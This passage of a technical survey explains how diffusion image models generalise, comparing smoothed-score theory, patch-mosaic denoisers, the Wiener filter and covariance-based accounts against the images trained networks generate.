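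Small experiments support this account. Two-layer networks trained with weight decay on the two points −1 and +1 learned scores very close to the three-piece function, and stronger weight decay gave more smoothing. When a network was trained on four points on a line in the plane, its samples spread along the line much as the formula predicts. Networks trained without weight decay on points around a circle also interpolated, but nearly in straight lines, so the samples formed a polygon. With eight points on a circle of radius 1, the middle of each side would lie at radius 0.92, inside the circle. The most complex data tested were two-dimensional curved surfaces in spaces of up to 20 dimensions.

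### Smoothing as an explanation of creativity

In July 2026, Google Research presented this work to a wider audience in the post *Towards demystifying the creativity of diffusion models* (Chen, 2026). Chen describes creativity, the ability to generate new data, as "a mathematical consequence" of networks learning a smoothed score. The post illustrates this with the points −1 and +1, then extends it to drug molecules and images, where a model could produce a new cat picture that combines traces of two others. Chen calls the work an initial effort and says creativity "might actually be a predictable mathematical result".

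Chen's proof covers only equally spaced points on a line, at low noise, and a minimisation problem that stands in for training. It does not show that gradient descent finds the smoothed function. For training without weight decay, Chen cites a theorem about a different type of loss as a reason to expect the same effect, but acknowledges that the theorem does not apply directly.

The restriction to low noise is less of a problem for images than it appears. Two random CIFAR-10 images are about 39 apart, so rescaling that distance to 2 reduces a noise level of σ = 4 to about 0.2. Bertrand and colleagues found that a trained network can still turn a sample at σ = 4 into something new, so low noise in the two-point case corresponds to levels that matter for copying images.

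In Gu and colleagues' experiments, only very strong weight decay reduced copying much, so practical networks must get most of their smoothness from something else. Gabriel and colleagues conjecture that part of it comes from the neural tangent kernel, because a very wide network learns the empirical score averaged with a kernel that its architecture determines. That kernel need not be a bump of a single width in pixel space.

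Measurements on image networks only partly agree with the idea of smoothing. Zhou and colleagues found the reduced expansion between training images that smoothing predicts, but in a network that copied its training images. Song and colleagues observed selective underfitting, in which larger networks come closer to the empirical score only near the training images. If larger networks simply smoothed less, they would come closer to it everywhere.

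The strongest evidence that smoothing over whole images does not fully explain generalisation is that diffusion models generate sharp new pictures. A smoothed mixture returns weighted averages (barycentres) of training images, and the average of several unaligned photographs is a blur. Scarvelis and colleagues count smoothness among the properties that help networks generalise, but they consider barycentres unsuitable on their own for high-dimensional data with few examples, which is the usual situation with images.

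## Mixtures over image patches

Small patches of photographs resemble one another much more closely than whole photographs do. A patch of sky in one picture can match the sky in many others. Several closed-form denoisers therefore keep the softmax average over training examples but compute it separately for each neighbourhood of the image.

### A separate softmax for each pixel

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, start from the structure of convolutional networks. Each layer computes its output at a pixel from a small window of the previous layer, using the same weights at every position. The output at a pixel therefore depends only on input pixels within a certain distance (locality), and shifting the input image shifts the output by the same amount (translation equivariance). The empirical denoiser has neither property, because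 the weight it gives each training image depends on every pixel and it compares images only in their original positions. Kamb and Ganguli derive the function that minimises the training loss among functions with both properties.

Take locality first. Fix a pixel u, let Ω be the square patch of P × P pixels around it, and write x_Ω for the part of the noisy image x inside the patch. The output at u may depend only on x_Ω. Because the noise is independent across pixels, the noised patches of a training image have a Gaussian density centred on its clean patch. The argument for whole images then applies to patches without change, and the best output is the average of the clean pixel given the noisy patch:

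D(x; σ)ᵤ = Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ(u), with wᵢ ∝ exp(−‖x_Ω − xᵢ_Ω‖²/2σ²),

where xᵢ(u) is the value of training image i at pixel u. To compute it, a program

1. cuts out the noisy patch around u,
2. measures its squared distance to the patch at the same place in every training image,
3. turns the distances into softmax weights, and
4. averages the centre pixels of the training patches with these weights.

Kamb and Ganguli's local score machine repeats the calculation for each pixel, with new weights. If the patch covers the whole image, all pixels share one set of weights and the formula is the empirical denoiser again.

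Equivariance requires applying the same function to a patch wherever it lies in the image, so the sum must include patches from every position of every training image. For 3 × 3 patches inside a CIFAR-10 image, this raises the number of candidates from 50,000 to 45 million. Kamb and Ganguli call the result the equivariant local score machine. Equivariance without locality achieves very little, because the sampler then returns training images shifted horizontally or vertically.

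Most networks pad the image with zeros before each convolution, which breaks equivariance near the border. The zeros in a patch indicate its position. Kamb and Ganguli therefore compare a patch at the edge only with training patches at the same distance from that edge, and a corner patch only with training patches from the same position.

The image counterpart of the training points −1 and +1 is a dataset of one black image (every pixel −1) and one white image (every pixel +1). The local denoiser at a pixel is tanh(S/σ²), where S is the sum of the noisy values in its patch. At σ = 1, a single pixel with value 0.2 gives an output of 0.20, as in the one-dimensional example. Nine pixels with an average of 0.2 give 0.95. A larger patch provides more evidence about the source image, so its softmax concentrates on one training example at a higher noise level.

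### Choosing the patches

The formula does not specify a patch size, and trained networks do not use a single size. Kamb and Ganguli measured how strongly the output at the centre pixel responds to each input pixel, and found the responsive area shrinks as the noise falls. They therefore choose a patch size for each noise level by running the network on a set of starting noises, comparing its predictions with the formula's for a range of sizes, and taking the median of the best-matching sizes. The sizes fall to 3 × 3 pixels for the last steps. They have no method for predicting the sizes in advance.

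Niedoba and colleagues explored the same idea concurrently in their study comparing four CIFAR-10 networks with the empirical denoiser. They measured the same kind of sensitivity in a U-Net by averaging the size of its gradients over 1,000 noised images. Half of the sensitivity lay within a 3 × 3 patch at σ = 0.03 and within a 13 × 13 patch at σ = 30. Their explanation is that a local calculation approximates the training target well for most noised training images. At low noise, a small patch is enough to identify its source image, and at high noise both the patch and the whole image give almost uniform weights. The two calculations differ mainly at intermediate noise, which is also where the networks deviate from the empirical denoiser.

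One of the two denoisers uses square patches. The other derives its patches from the gradients. For each output pixel, it adds input pixels in order of sensitivity until they account for a chosen share of the total sensitivity, so the patches can have any shape. Both denoisers estimate every pixel of a patch, not only the centre, and each pixel of the final image is the mean of the estimates from all the patches that cover it.

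Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, find the patches without a network by using the Wiener filter, a matrix computed from the covariance of the training images. Each row of the matrix contains the coefficients of the noisy pixel values for one output value. They divide each row by its largest entry and keep the positions whose scaled entries exceed a threshold of 0.02 or 0.05. These positions form the patch for that output value, and the softmax average then works as before.

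A simple model shows why such patches grow with the noise. The model is a long row of pixels with unit variance, in which the correlation between two pixels is 0.95 raised to the power of their distance. The Wiener coefficients then fall off geometrically on both sides of the output pixel. With a threshold of 0.02, the patch is 3 pixels wide at σ = 0.1, 25 at σ = 1 and 129 at σ = 10. At low noise the filter relies mostly on the output pixel's own noisy value, and as the noise grows it has to use pixels further away.

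Lukoianov and colleagues conclude that locality comes from the statistics of the images, not from convolutions. This fits Niedoba and colleagues' finding that transformers, which have no built-in locality, behave much like U-Nets.

Kamb and Ganguli suggest another reason for the shrinking patches. A smaller patch has fewer dimensions in which two training images can differ, so its mixture separates into distinct peaks only at lower noise. They suspect that a network uses the largest patch that doesn't require it to represent too many separate peaks. As a rough check, the table applies the collapse formula for whole images, σ_c² = σ_data²/(n^(2/d) − 1), to the patch sizes that Niedoba and colleagues tuned to a CIFAR-10 network, with n = 50,000, σ_data = 0.5 and three colour values per pixel.

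| Noise level σ | Best square patch | Collapse level of that patch |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 23 × 23 | 4.3 |
| 3.3 | 15 × 15 | 2.8 |
| 1.9 | 11 × 11 | 2.0 |
| 1.1 | 7 × 7 | 1.3 |
| 0.59 | 5 × 5 | 0.86 |
| 0.30 | 3 × 3 | 0.45 |

At each noise level, the best patch size is about where one training patch begins to dominate the softmax. Larger patches would reproduce a single training image, and smaller ones would discard information. The formula assumes independent Gaussian pixels, but real pixels are strongly correlated, so the agreement supports the suggestion without proving it.

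### Patch mosaics

Sampling with the local denoiser still leads to collapse, but each pixel collapses separately. The flow at pixel u is (x(u) − D(x; σ)ᵤ)/σ, which stays bounded as σ goes to zero only if x(u) approaches the denoiser's output. In the same limit, the softmax puts all its weight on the nearest training patch. Kamb and Ganguli prove that if the flow settles, every pixel of the sample equals the centre pixel of the training patch closest to the sample patch around it. They call such an image a locally consistent patch mosaic. Distant pixels can take their values from different training images, but neighbouring pixels constrain each other because their patches overlap.

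For the black and white images with 3 × 3 patches, the condition requires every pixel to have the majority colour of its patch. An isolated white pixel fails because eight of the nine pixels in its patch are black. A white stripe two pixels wide passes because each of its pixels has at least six white pixels in its patch. On a 32 × 32 image whose edges wrap round, vertical stripes alone give about 4.9 million valid images from a training set of two.

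Local rules can also produce patterns much larger than a patch. *How Out-of-Equilibrium Phase Transitions can Seed Pattern Formation in Trained Diffusion Models* (Ambrogioni, 2026) analyses how these patterns grow from an even grey in this black and white example. Near grey, the denoiser is approximately S/σ². In the notation used here, a faint uniform tint grows under the deterministic flow once σ is below 3, the square root of the number of pixels in the patch. A wave of light and dark eight pixels long starts growing almost as early, at σ = 2.7, so different regions drift towards black or white depending on the starting noise. The exact mixture's denoiser depends only on the sum over the whole image, so only the uniform tint can grow. Ambrogioni found that resistance to broad patterns weakens in the same way in convolutional networks trained on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of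 clothes) and in large ImageNet models, at the noise levels where their images take shape.

The same independence between distant regions produces errors. Kamb and Ganguli's Fashion-MNIST networks generated trousers with three legs, tops with three arms and shoes with two toes. Extra limbs and fingers are common faults of image generators. Started from the same noise, the equivariant formula, which requires no training, produced the same mistakes as the networks. Its patches are less than about five pixels wide for the last 30% of the process, so one part of the image develops into a trouser leg regardless of how many legs are elsewhere.

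*Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works out when a local denoiser has too little information. It divides an image into a small region to denoise, a ring around it and everything else, and measures how much information the distant part adds about the region beyond what the ring provides. If it adds none, the local score is exact. The black and white images illustrate this. At σ = 10, the sign of the sum over all 1,024 pixels misidentifies the image 0.07% of the time, compared with 38% for a 3 × 3 patch. At σ = 100, even the whole image gives little information about its colour, and at σ = 1 a patch is enough. A denoiser needs the distant pixels only between these levels, which is also when the sample becomes committed to black or white.

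Liu and colleagues prove that local denoising fails only while the sample's class is being decided. They assume that the class label accounts for a fixed share of the dependence between distant regions, as when stripes on one side of an animal predict stripes on the other. Consistent with this assumption, giving Stable Diffusion 3 a text description of the image reduced the average gap between its predictions with and without distant context.

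### Filtered posterior mean collections

All of these methods are special cases of one formula, which Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026), in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, set out in order to compare and improve them. Its building block is an average of whole training images with weights

wᵢ ∝ exp(−Σₖ qₖ (x(k) − xᵢ(k))²/2σ²),

where k runs over all pixel values. The numbers qₖ determine how much each pixel value counts in the comparison. With every qₖ equal to 1, the average is the empirical denoiser. Setting qₖ to 1 inside a patch and 0 outside gives the patch comparison of the previous sections.

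A collection contains L such averages, μ₁ to μ_L, each with its own q. A second set of weights, r₁ to r_L, determines which pixels of the output each average fills in:

D(x; σ) = Σₗ rₗ μₗ / Σₗ rₗ,

with the multiplication and division done separately for each pixel value. The images in the average may also differ from the training set, for example by including shifted copies.

| Method | Pixels compared | Pixels filled in by each average | Images averaged |
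|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mixture | All | All | Training set |
| Local score machine | Square patch | Centre pixel | Training set |
| Equivariant local score machine | Square patch | Centre pixel | Training set and shifted copies |
| Niedoba and colleagues, square | Square patch | The same patch | Training set |
| Niedoba and colleagues, gradients | Pixels with the largest network gradients | The same pixels | Training set |
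| Lukoianov and colleagues | Pixel values with large Wiener coefficients | One pixel value | Training set |

In every earlier method, q and r consist of zeros and ones, so a pixel at the edge of a patch counts as much as one next to the centre, and a pixel just outside is ignored. Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood let the weights take any non-negative value and adjust them by gradient descent until the collection's output matches that of a trained U-Net on noised training images. They leave the source images out of the average during fitting, because at low noise very large values of q would otherwise pick out the source and make the fit look perfect.

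They also tested larger sets of images to average over. Adding shifted, rotated or rescaled copies of the training images improved the match to the network at low noise, but some made it worse at higher noise, where the patches are large and implausible images do harm. Mirror images and new samples from a diffusion model helped at all three noise levels tested. The mixed result for shifted copies suggests that translation equivariance describes networks with attention less well than purely convolutional ones, although on CIFAR-10 the equivariant machine still matched the network better than the plain local one did.

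### Samples from the same starting noise

Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood generated 1,000 images with each denoiser and with a trained U-Net, NCSN++, using the same starting noise. This is a harder test than comparing outputs on the same noisy input, because errors accumulate over the sampling steps. The table gives the mean r² and the mean squared error in units of 0.01, for pixel values between −1 and 1. AFHQ contains animal faces, and the FFHQ and AFHQ images are 64 × 64 pixels.

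| Denoiser | CIFAR-10 r² | CIFAR-10 error | FFHQ r² | FFHQ error | AFHQ r² | AFHQ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mixture | −0.14 | 17.9 | 0.06 | 20.7 | −0.23 | 22.1 |
| Wiener filter | 0.72 | 5.5 | 0.73 | 6.1 | 0.68 | 6.3 |
| Local score machine | 0.58 | 7.2 | 0.72 | 6.2 | 0.60 | 7.0 |
| Equivariant local score machine | 0.66 | 6.1 | – | – | – | – |
| Square patches | 0.57 | 5.6 | 0.66 | 5.7 | 0.48 | 6.6 |
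| Gradient patches | 0.67 | 4.2 | 0.74 | 4.5 | 0.58 | 5.7 |
| Covariance patches | 0.69 | 4.3 | 0.69 | 4.8 | 0.38 | 6.9 |
| Tuned version with network samples | 0.76 | 3.7 | 0.75 | 4.6 | 0.67 | 5.2 |
| A second network (DDPM++) | 0.93 | 1.5 | 0.94 | 1.2 | 0.85 | 2.5 |

The exact mixture is worse than predicting the mean on two of the three datasets, while the patch methods explain much of the variance in the network's images. But the patch methods do not clearly beat the Wiener filter, which keeps no training images. On CIFAR-10 the filter has a higher r² than every patch method except the tuned one, and on AFHQ it has the highest r² of any formula.

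Mean squared error gives a different ranking. On CIFAR-10 the gradient and covariance patches have errors of 4.2 and 4.3, clearly below the Wiener filter's 5.5, although the simpler square patches are no better than the filter. If r² were computed over all the images together, the two measures would have to give the same ranking, so the r² values are presumably averages over single images. An error of a given size then counts for more in a low-contrast image. Neither measure is the right one in itself, so whether patches beat the Wiener filter depends on which measure is used.

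The results also depend heavily on the covariance method's threshold. The table uses 0.02 for FFHQ and AFHQ, as Lukoianov and colleagues recommend. Raising it to 0.05 increased r² on AFHQ from 0.38 to 0.67 and lowered the error from 6.9 to 5.1. On FFHQ the error fell to 4.2. With this change, the covariance patches have a lower error than the tuned version on both datasets.

Niedoba and colleagues had earlier used SSCD, the copy-detection network, to compare CIFAR-10 samples started from the same noise. Samples made with gradient patches had an average similarity of 0.55 to those of the trained networks. The exact mixture and a purely Gaussian model both scored 0.34, and the smoothed mixture of Scarvelis and colleagues scored 0.23. Two images usually count as copies if their similarity is above 0.6, so the average for gradient patches was just below that threshold.

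### Higher scores for convolutional networks

Kamb and Ganguli report much better agreement. The table gives their median r² between a network's images and those from the better of their two formulas.

| Network | Dataset | Patch formula | Exact mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| U-Net | CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| ResNet | CelebA | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| U-Net | CelebA | 0.90 | 0.55 |
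| U-Net with attention | CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

Much of the difference comes from the networks. The first four have no attention layers, which let distant parts of an image influence each other directly. Kamb and Ganguli also left out normalisation layers, because these could pass information across the image. In their ResNet, a plain stack of convolutions, each output pixel depends on at most a 17 × 17 window of the input. These networks satisfy the theory's assumptions by design. For an existing U-Net with attention, r² falls to 0.77, closer to the 0.66 that the same formula achieves in the later comparison, where the networks also have attention.

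The test was also easier in other ways. Kamb and Ganguli calibrated the patch sizes to each convolutional network separately. Their CIFAR-10 networks received a class label, and the formula averaged only over images of that class. They also report the median of 100 images, which the worst failures barely affect, instead of a mean over 1,000. Such choices matter a lot, since the exact mixture scores about 0.4 on CIFAR-10 in their test and −0.14 in the other. The number of sampling steps also matters. The U-Net's agreement on CIFAR-10 was 0.90 with 150 steps and 0.82 with 20, and Kamb and Ganguli have no explanation for this.

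The CelebA results show the role of position. The ResNet's portraits best matched the equivariant formula, while the U-Net's best matched the plain local one, with 0.90 against 0.85. The U-Net's window covers the whole image, so it can infer each pixel's position from the distance to the border. This helps with aligned portraits, where eyes and mouths always appear in about the same places, and the U-Net's faces were better structured than the ResNet's.

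When the network had attention, its image usually contained a recognisable object, and the formula's image resembled it closely but was less coherent, as if the network had cut the object out of the mosaic and smoothed the background. In other cases, both images were meaningless and nearly identical, or the network's image was coherent but looked little like the mosaic. Kamb and Ganguli leave a quantitative theory of attention to future work.

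### Fitted weights and missing coherence

The best formula in the CIFAR-10 comparison leads because it uses a network's outputs. Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood fitted its weights to the outputs of DDPM++ and doubled its set of images with samples from the same network. They tested it against NCSN++ to keep fitting and testing separate, but the two networks' samples agree with an r² of 0.93, so the separation is slight. The formula also has many fitted weights. A CIFAR-10 collection has 1,024 averages, one per pixel, each with 3,072 values of q and 3,072 of r. That makes about 6.3 million weights per noise level and 113 million across the sampler's 18 levels, as many as in a large image network.

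All this tuning raised r² on CIFAR-10 from 0.67 to 0.76, with 0.03 of the gain coming from the added network samples. On FFHQ, r² rose by only 0.01 and the squared error became slightly worse. The other methods depend less on networks. The gradient patches need a trained network to define them, and the square patches need one to choose their sizes. Only the covariance patches come from the data alone, apart from the threshold. A later section discusses how far a formula fitted to a network also explains the network.

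None of the patch formulas generates images as good as a network's. Niedoba and colleagues ran a formula and a network from the same noise. On FFHQ, both would produce a brown-haired person against a blue background, but the formula made small errors at intermediate noise, and these compounded into visible artefacts. The tuned version's images look much like the untuned one's, with too much fine detail and no global coherence. Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood point out that all three datasets mostly contain pictures of a single subject, so more complex scenes may be harder still. The formulas are also slower than a network, because every step requires comparisons with the whole training set.

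They suggest two ways to improve the kernel. Currently, q weights each pixel separately, but a full matrix could account for correlations between pixels. The weights could also depend on the noisy image, not just the noise level. Both changes would add parameters to fit.

### Small changes to the U-Net

Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, challenge the idea that locality or the data statistics can account for what a network generates. They trained variants of one U-Net on the same 1,000 CelebA portraits and started them all from the same noise:

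| Variant | Generated portraits |
|---|---|
| Default, three pooling layers | Fairly realistic and new |
| Four pooling layers | Mostly copies of training images |
| Two pooling layers | Strongly distorted |
| Fewer channels | Blurred |
| Edges that wrap round instead of zero padding | Features in the wrong places |

Pooling layers shrink the image inside the network, so each one added widens the area that an output pixel can depend on. The first three rows therefore agree with the patch theory, in which large patches lead to copies and small ones to incoherent mosaics. The wrapped edges also fit, since the network loses its information about position. The blurred portraits do not fit, because the network that produced them had the same window and data as the default one, and a mosaic of pixels from sharp photographs should not be blurred. The number of channels limits that network's capacity,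 which the patch formulas do not represent.

Other experiments by Levine and Weiss show that locality is neither necessary nor sufficient. Fully connected networks, which have no locality, copied the 1,000 portraits when their narrowest layer had 1,000 units, but generated new, less detailed faces when it had 500 or 100. Levine and Weiss also tested a polynomial denoiser restricted to patches that shrink as the noise decreases, as in Kamb and Ganguli's theory. Locality changed some visual details but did not produce good new images. They conclude that a diffusion model succeeds only if the bias of its architecture suits the particular data.

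These results are pictures from a handful of runs, without copy rates or quality scores. The small training set probably also exaggerates the differences. Gu and colleagues found that their default U-Net could memorise about 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, so 1,000 portraits may lie near the boundary between copying and generating, where a small change in capacity has a large effect. With 50,000 images, two different, well-tuned U-Nets generated nearly the same pictures from the same noise. The patch formulas approximate the behaviour such networks share, but they have no term for capacity, which separates these networks from those that copy or blur.

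## Descriptions that do not refer to single training images

The Wiener filter uses only the mean and covariance of the training images, yet on CIFAR-10 its samples matched a trained network's samples with a higher r² than those of any patch formula without fitted weights. Several groups therefore describe trained denoisers by statistics or features that many images share, rather than as a mixture over individual training images.

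### Shrinkage along principal components

The filter minimises the same loss as the exact mixture, but over a smaller class of functions. Suppose the denoiser must have the form D(x) = Wx + b, with a matrix W and a constant vector b. If the data have mean zero, b drops out. Write Σ for the covariance matrix of the training images. The average of ‖W(x₀ + σz) − x₀‖² over images and noise is then the trace of

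(W − I)Σ(W − I)ᵀ + σ²WWᵀ.

Its derivative vanishes when W(Σ + σ²I) = Σ. The principal components of the data are the eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … of Σ, and the eigenvalue λₖ is the variance of the data along uₖ. Along each of them W multiplies by a single number, so with the mean μ restored the filter is

D(x; σ) = μ + Σₖ λₖ/(λₖ + σ²) · [uₖ·(x − μ)] uₖ.

The filter barely changes directions in which the data vary much more than the noise, and it shrinks the others towards the mean. Li, Dai and Qu (2024), in *Understanding Generalizability of Diffusion Models Requires Rethinking the Hidden Gaussian Structure*, prove that this filter is the best linear denoiser for any data with a finite mean and covariance. If the data are Gaussian, no nonlinear denoiser does better.

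Suppose each image consists of two neighbouring pixels, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. The principal components are their common brightness, with variance 1.9, and their difference, with variance 0.1. The table shows what the filter does to the noisy image (2, 0).

| σ | Factor for common brightness | Factor for difference | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.001 | (0.02, 0.02) |
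| 1 | 0.66 | 0.09 | (0.75, 0.56) |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.91 | (1.90, 0.09) |

At σ = 1 the filter treats most of the difference as noise, because real pairs of pixels rarely differ by 2.

The sampling flow also has an exact solution, which Wang and Vastola (2024) use in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models* to describe how an image forms. Along uₖ, the distance from the mean shrinks in proportion to √(λₖ + σ²). Starting from noise of size 80, the two components in the example end with typical sizes of 1.38 and 0.32, which are their standard deviations in the data. The denoiser's estimate of each component reaches 71% of its final value when σ has fallen to that component's standard deviation, so components with high variance settle first. In photographs, this means that broad features such as background colour and layout settle before edges and textures.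 The final image depends only on the starting noise, the mean and the covariance.

### How close networks come to the filter

At high noise even the exact mixture behaves like the Wiener filter, as Dodson and colleagues proved. Wang and Vastola's argument expands the softmax weights around the mean of the dataset. When σ is much larger than the spread of the whole dataset, the weight of image xᵢ is approximately

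wᵢ ≈ (1/n)(1 + (x − μ)·(xᵢ − μ)/σ²),

and the weighted average then depends on the images only through μ and Σ. For CIFAR-10 the spread is about 28, so the argument applies only far above that level.

In practice the agreement extends to much lower noise levels. Wang and Vastola evaluated three of the networks that Karras and colleagues trained, on CIFAR-10, FFHQ and AFHQ, at inputs of pure noise. Above σ = 1.08, the filter's score accounted for more than 99% of the squared length of the network's score. A high percentage is easier to reach at high noise, where the input makes up most of the score whatever the denoiser returns. For CIFAR-10, an unexplained 1% corresponds to an error in the denoised image of about 0.11 per pixel value at σ = 1.08, which is a fifth of the pixel standard deviation, and of 1.0 at σ = 10.

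Sampling is a stricter test. On CIFAR-10, the filter's sampling path stayed close to the network's until σ fell to about 1.9, whereas the exact mixture's path diverged from the network's below σ = 15. Wang and Vastola then skipped the early steps by starting from the filter's solution at an intermediate noise level. Starting at σ = 12.9 reduced a CIFAR-10 network's evaluations from 35 to 25 and its FID from 1.96 to 1.93, but starting at σ = 5.3 raised the FID to 2.12. So above σ ≈ 13, the network adds almost nothing to what the covariance already provides.

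At low noise neither description fits. Wang and Vastola grouped the training images into clusters and built a Gaussian mixture with one component per cluster, each with its own mean and covariance. One cluster gives the Wiener filter, and one cluster per image gives the exact mixture. For CIFAR-10 the match with the network improved up to about 100 clusters, or 500 images per cluster, and then worsened. But on handwritten digits at σ ≈ 0.1, the network's score nearly vanished along the lines and triangles between three test images. None of the fitted mixtures reproduced this, though it resembles the flat region in Chen's smoothed score.

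Li, Dai and Qu fitted a linear function to the outputs of trained networks at each of ten noise levels. The fitted functions were nearly identical to the Wiener filter. Part of this agreement is automatic, because for any dataset the best denoiser's remaining error is uncorrelated with every function of the noisy input, which makes the Wiener filter its best linear approximation. This also holds for the empirical denoiser, even though it copies training images.

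The size of the nonlinear remainder is more informative. Above σ = 20 and below σ = 0.1, the network's output differed from the filter's by less than 0.05 per pixel value. In between, where the picture takes shape, the difference was larger, but the exact mixture was further from the network than the filter was. Three changes brought networks closer to the filter in this range:

- More data: with a fixed network of 64 million parameters, the difference fell as the training set grew from 68 to 70,000 portraits.
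- Less capacity: with 1,094 portraits, the difference fell as the network shrank towards 64,000 parameters.
- Less training: the large network on 1,094 portraits approached the filter for about 840 epochs, then moved away and began to copy.

The last result agrees with the theories of training time, in which a network learns the broad shape of the score before it learns the fields around single examples. Wang and Vastola saw the same order on full datasets. At low noise, the networks' scores first approached the filter's and then moved away from them. But Li, Dai and Qu acknowledge that the filter's images are clearly worse than a network's, especially for CIFAR-10, and that they cannot explain why gradient descent leads a nonlinear network so close to a linear solution.

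### How many images the covariance needs

The covariance of a dataset is far easier to estimate than its density. In *Generalization Dynamics of Linear Diffusion Models* (2026), Merger and Goldt calculate how a linear diffusion model improves with more training data. Their model samples from a Gaussian with the training set's mean and covariance, plus a small extra variance in every direction.

With fewer training images than dimensions, the images do not vary in some directions. The model treats these directions as noise, and its error is much larger on new images than on training images. Penalising large weights reduces the gap, and so does early stopping, because the model learns the directions that cause overfitting most slowly. The gap is smaller for images than for unstructured data, because the variances of their principal components fall roughly as a power of rank and the missing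 directions carry little variance.

When the number of examples n exceeds the dimension d, the linear model's error no longer depends on the kind of data. For Gaussian data, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, is about d/(4n) per dimension. For 50,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, that is 0.015. The linear model needs only a fixed multiple of d examples to reach an error this small, whereas the exact mixture needs a number that grows exponentially with d. Merger and Goldt found that U-Nets also stop overfitting badly at around n = d. Beyond that point they reach a lower test loss than the linear model, so they learn structure that the covariance does not capture.

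### Networks trained on separate images

If a network were a mixture over its own training images, two networks trained on different images should generate different pictures. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, using CelebA portraits of 80 × 80 pixels. They removed near-duplicates, drew two subsets with no image in common, and trained a U-Net with 7.6 million parameters on each. They then generated images from both networks, starting from the same noise. They did this for subsets ranging from 1 to 100,000 images each.

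| Images in each subset | Pictures from the two networks |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Near-copies of each network's own training images |
| 1,000 | Similar to a training image, with some regions distorted |
| 100,000 | Nearly identical to each other and unlike the training images |

When trained on 100,000 images, each network also denoised unseen portraits as well as those it had trained on. From some starting noises, though, the two networks' paths separated about halfway and led to different faces. Results were similar for photographs of bedrooms and for a plain convolutional network with 700,000 parameters, which needed only 20,000 bedrooms per subset at 32 × 32 pixels. Larger images required more training data, but not in proportion to the number of pixels.

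This is hard to explain with distances to single examples. At low noise, the exact mixture on each subset returns the nearest image in that subset, and the subsets have no images in common. Spreading the weight over a few neighbours does not help, because the neighbours also differ between subsets.

A defender of kernels can reply that two large samples from one distribution give similar local averages. If a kernel spreads its weight evenly over m images whose values have standard deviation s, the averages from two separate subsets differ by about s√(2/m), which is 14% of s for m = 100. This reply works for kernels that compare small patches, because any large collection of photographs contains many close matches for a small patch, and it could work for kernels that compare learned features. It fails for kernels that compare whole images, because a single example gets nearly all the weight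 once the noise level falls to about twelve times the data's standard deviation, even with 50,000 examples. The objection doesn't rule out the path-kernel sum either, because two sums with no example in common can have the same total. In the linear-denoiser example, any two training sets with the same mean square gave the same model.

### Harmonic bases

Kadkhodaie and colleagues explain the agreement by a preference built into the networks. They left out all additive constants, so a network's output equals its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the input, multiplied by the input. The Jacobian is nearly symmetric, and its eigenvectors eₖ and eigenvalues λₖ give

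D(x) = Σₖ λₖ(x) [eₖ(x)·x] eₖ(x).

This is also shrinkage, but the directions and factors depend on the noisy image, whereas the Wiener filter uses the same ones for all images at a given noise level. For a portrait, the eigenvectors were wave-like patterns that ran along the contours of the face and across its smooth areas, and the network suppressed the finer waves more strongly. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call these patterns geometry-adaptive harmonic bases.

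They tested the preference on artificial images. For smooth regions separated by smooth contours, bases of this kind are known to be nearly optimal, and the networks' error fell with the noise at close to the best possible rate. Pictures of a single disk vary in only five ways: the disk's two coordinates, its size and two brightness values. At low noise, the best denoiser therefore keeps five directions, but the network also kept several harmonic ones, which left unnecessary noise in the image.

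The last test rearranged the pixels of every portrait in the same random way. This preserves the distances between images and the variances of the principal components, so the exact mixture and the Wiener filter denoise shuffled faces just as well as ordinary ones. The network did much worse on the shuffled faces. So something absent from both formulas, probably the convolutions' reliance on neighbouring pixels, helps the network denoise natural images.

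However, harmonic bases cannot fully explain how models generate new images. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) reports evidence of them in convolutional U-Nets but finds that transformers do not appear to produce them. Transformers also generate new images, which resemble those that U-Nets generate from the same noise.

### When covariance accounts for the agreement

A simpler explanation is that the two subsets have almost the same covariance. In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) trained U-Nets and transformers on two separate sets of 30,000 portraits. From the same noise, all four networks generated similar faces, and the Wiener filters of the two sets gave nearly identical faces that resembled the networks'. Across starting noises, networks trained on different sets agreed more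 when their outputs were closer to the filter's, but the correlation was weak (0.24).

When a dataset was divided along one principal component, so that the two parts had different means or variances, networks trained on the parts agreed much less. This shows that agreement depends on shared statistics, but not that it depends on the covariance specifically, because dividing the data this way also changes which images are near any given input.

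Their theory describes what a limited sample does to the filter. Averaged over possible datasets of size n, the filter at noise variance σ² acts like the true filter at a larger noise variance κ, which solves

κ − σ² = (κ/n) Σₖ λₖ/(λₖ + κ).

If every direction has variance 1 and n = d, the filter at σ = 0.1 acts on average like the true filter at σ = 0.32. With n = 10d, it acts on average like the true filter at σ = 0.105. Small datasets therefore pull samples towards the mean, most strongly in the directions of low variance. It also takes more data for two datasets to give similar fine detail than similar broad features.

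Wang and colleagues trained pairs of networks on separate sets of 300 to 30,000 images each. Networks trained on up to 1,000 images mostly copied them, but from 3,000 images their samples were no closer to their own training images than to the other network's. As the theory predicts, the faces generated at 3,000 images were smooth and close to the average face, and the missing variance had returned at 30,000. Using only the covariance and n, the theory also predicted which starting noises would cause the most disagreement between networks, with a rank correlation of 0.33 over 1,000 starting noises. But the networks disagreed far more than the theory predicts, so covariance explains the broad similarity of their images but not the remaining differences.

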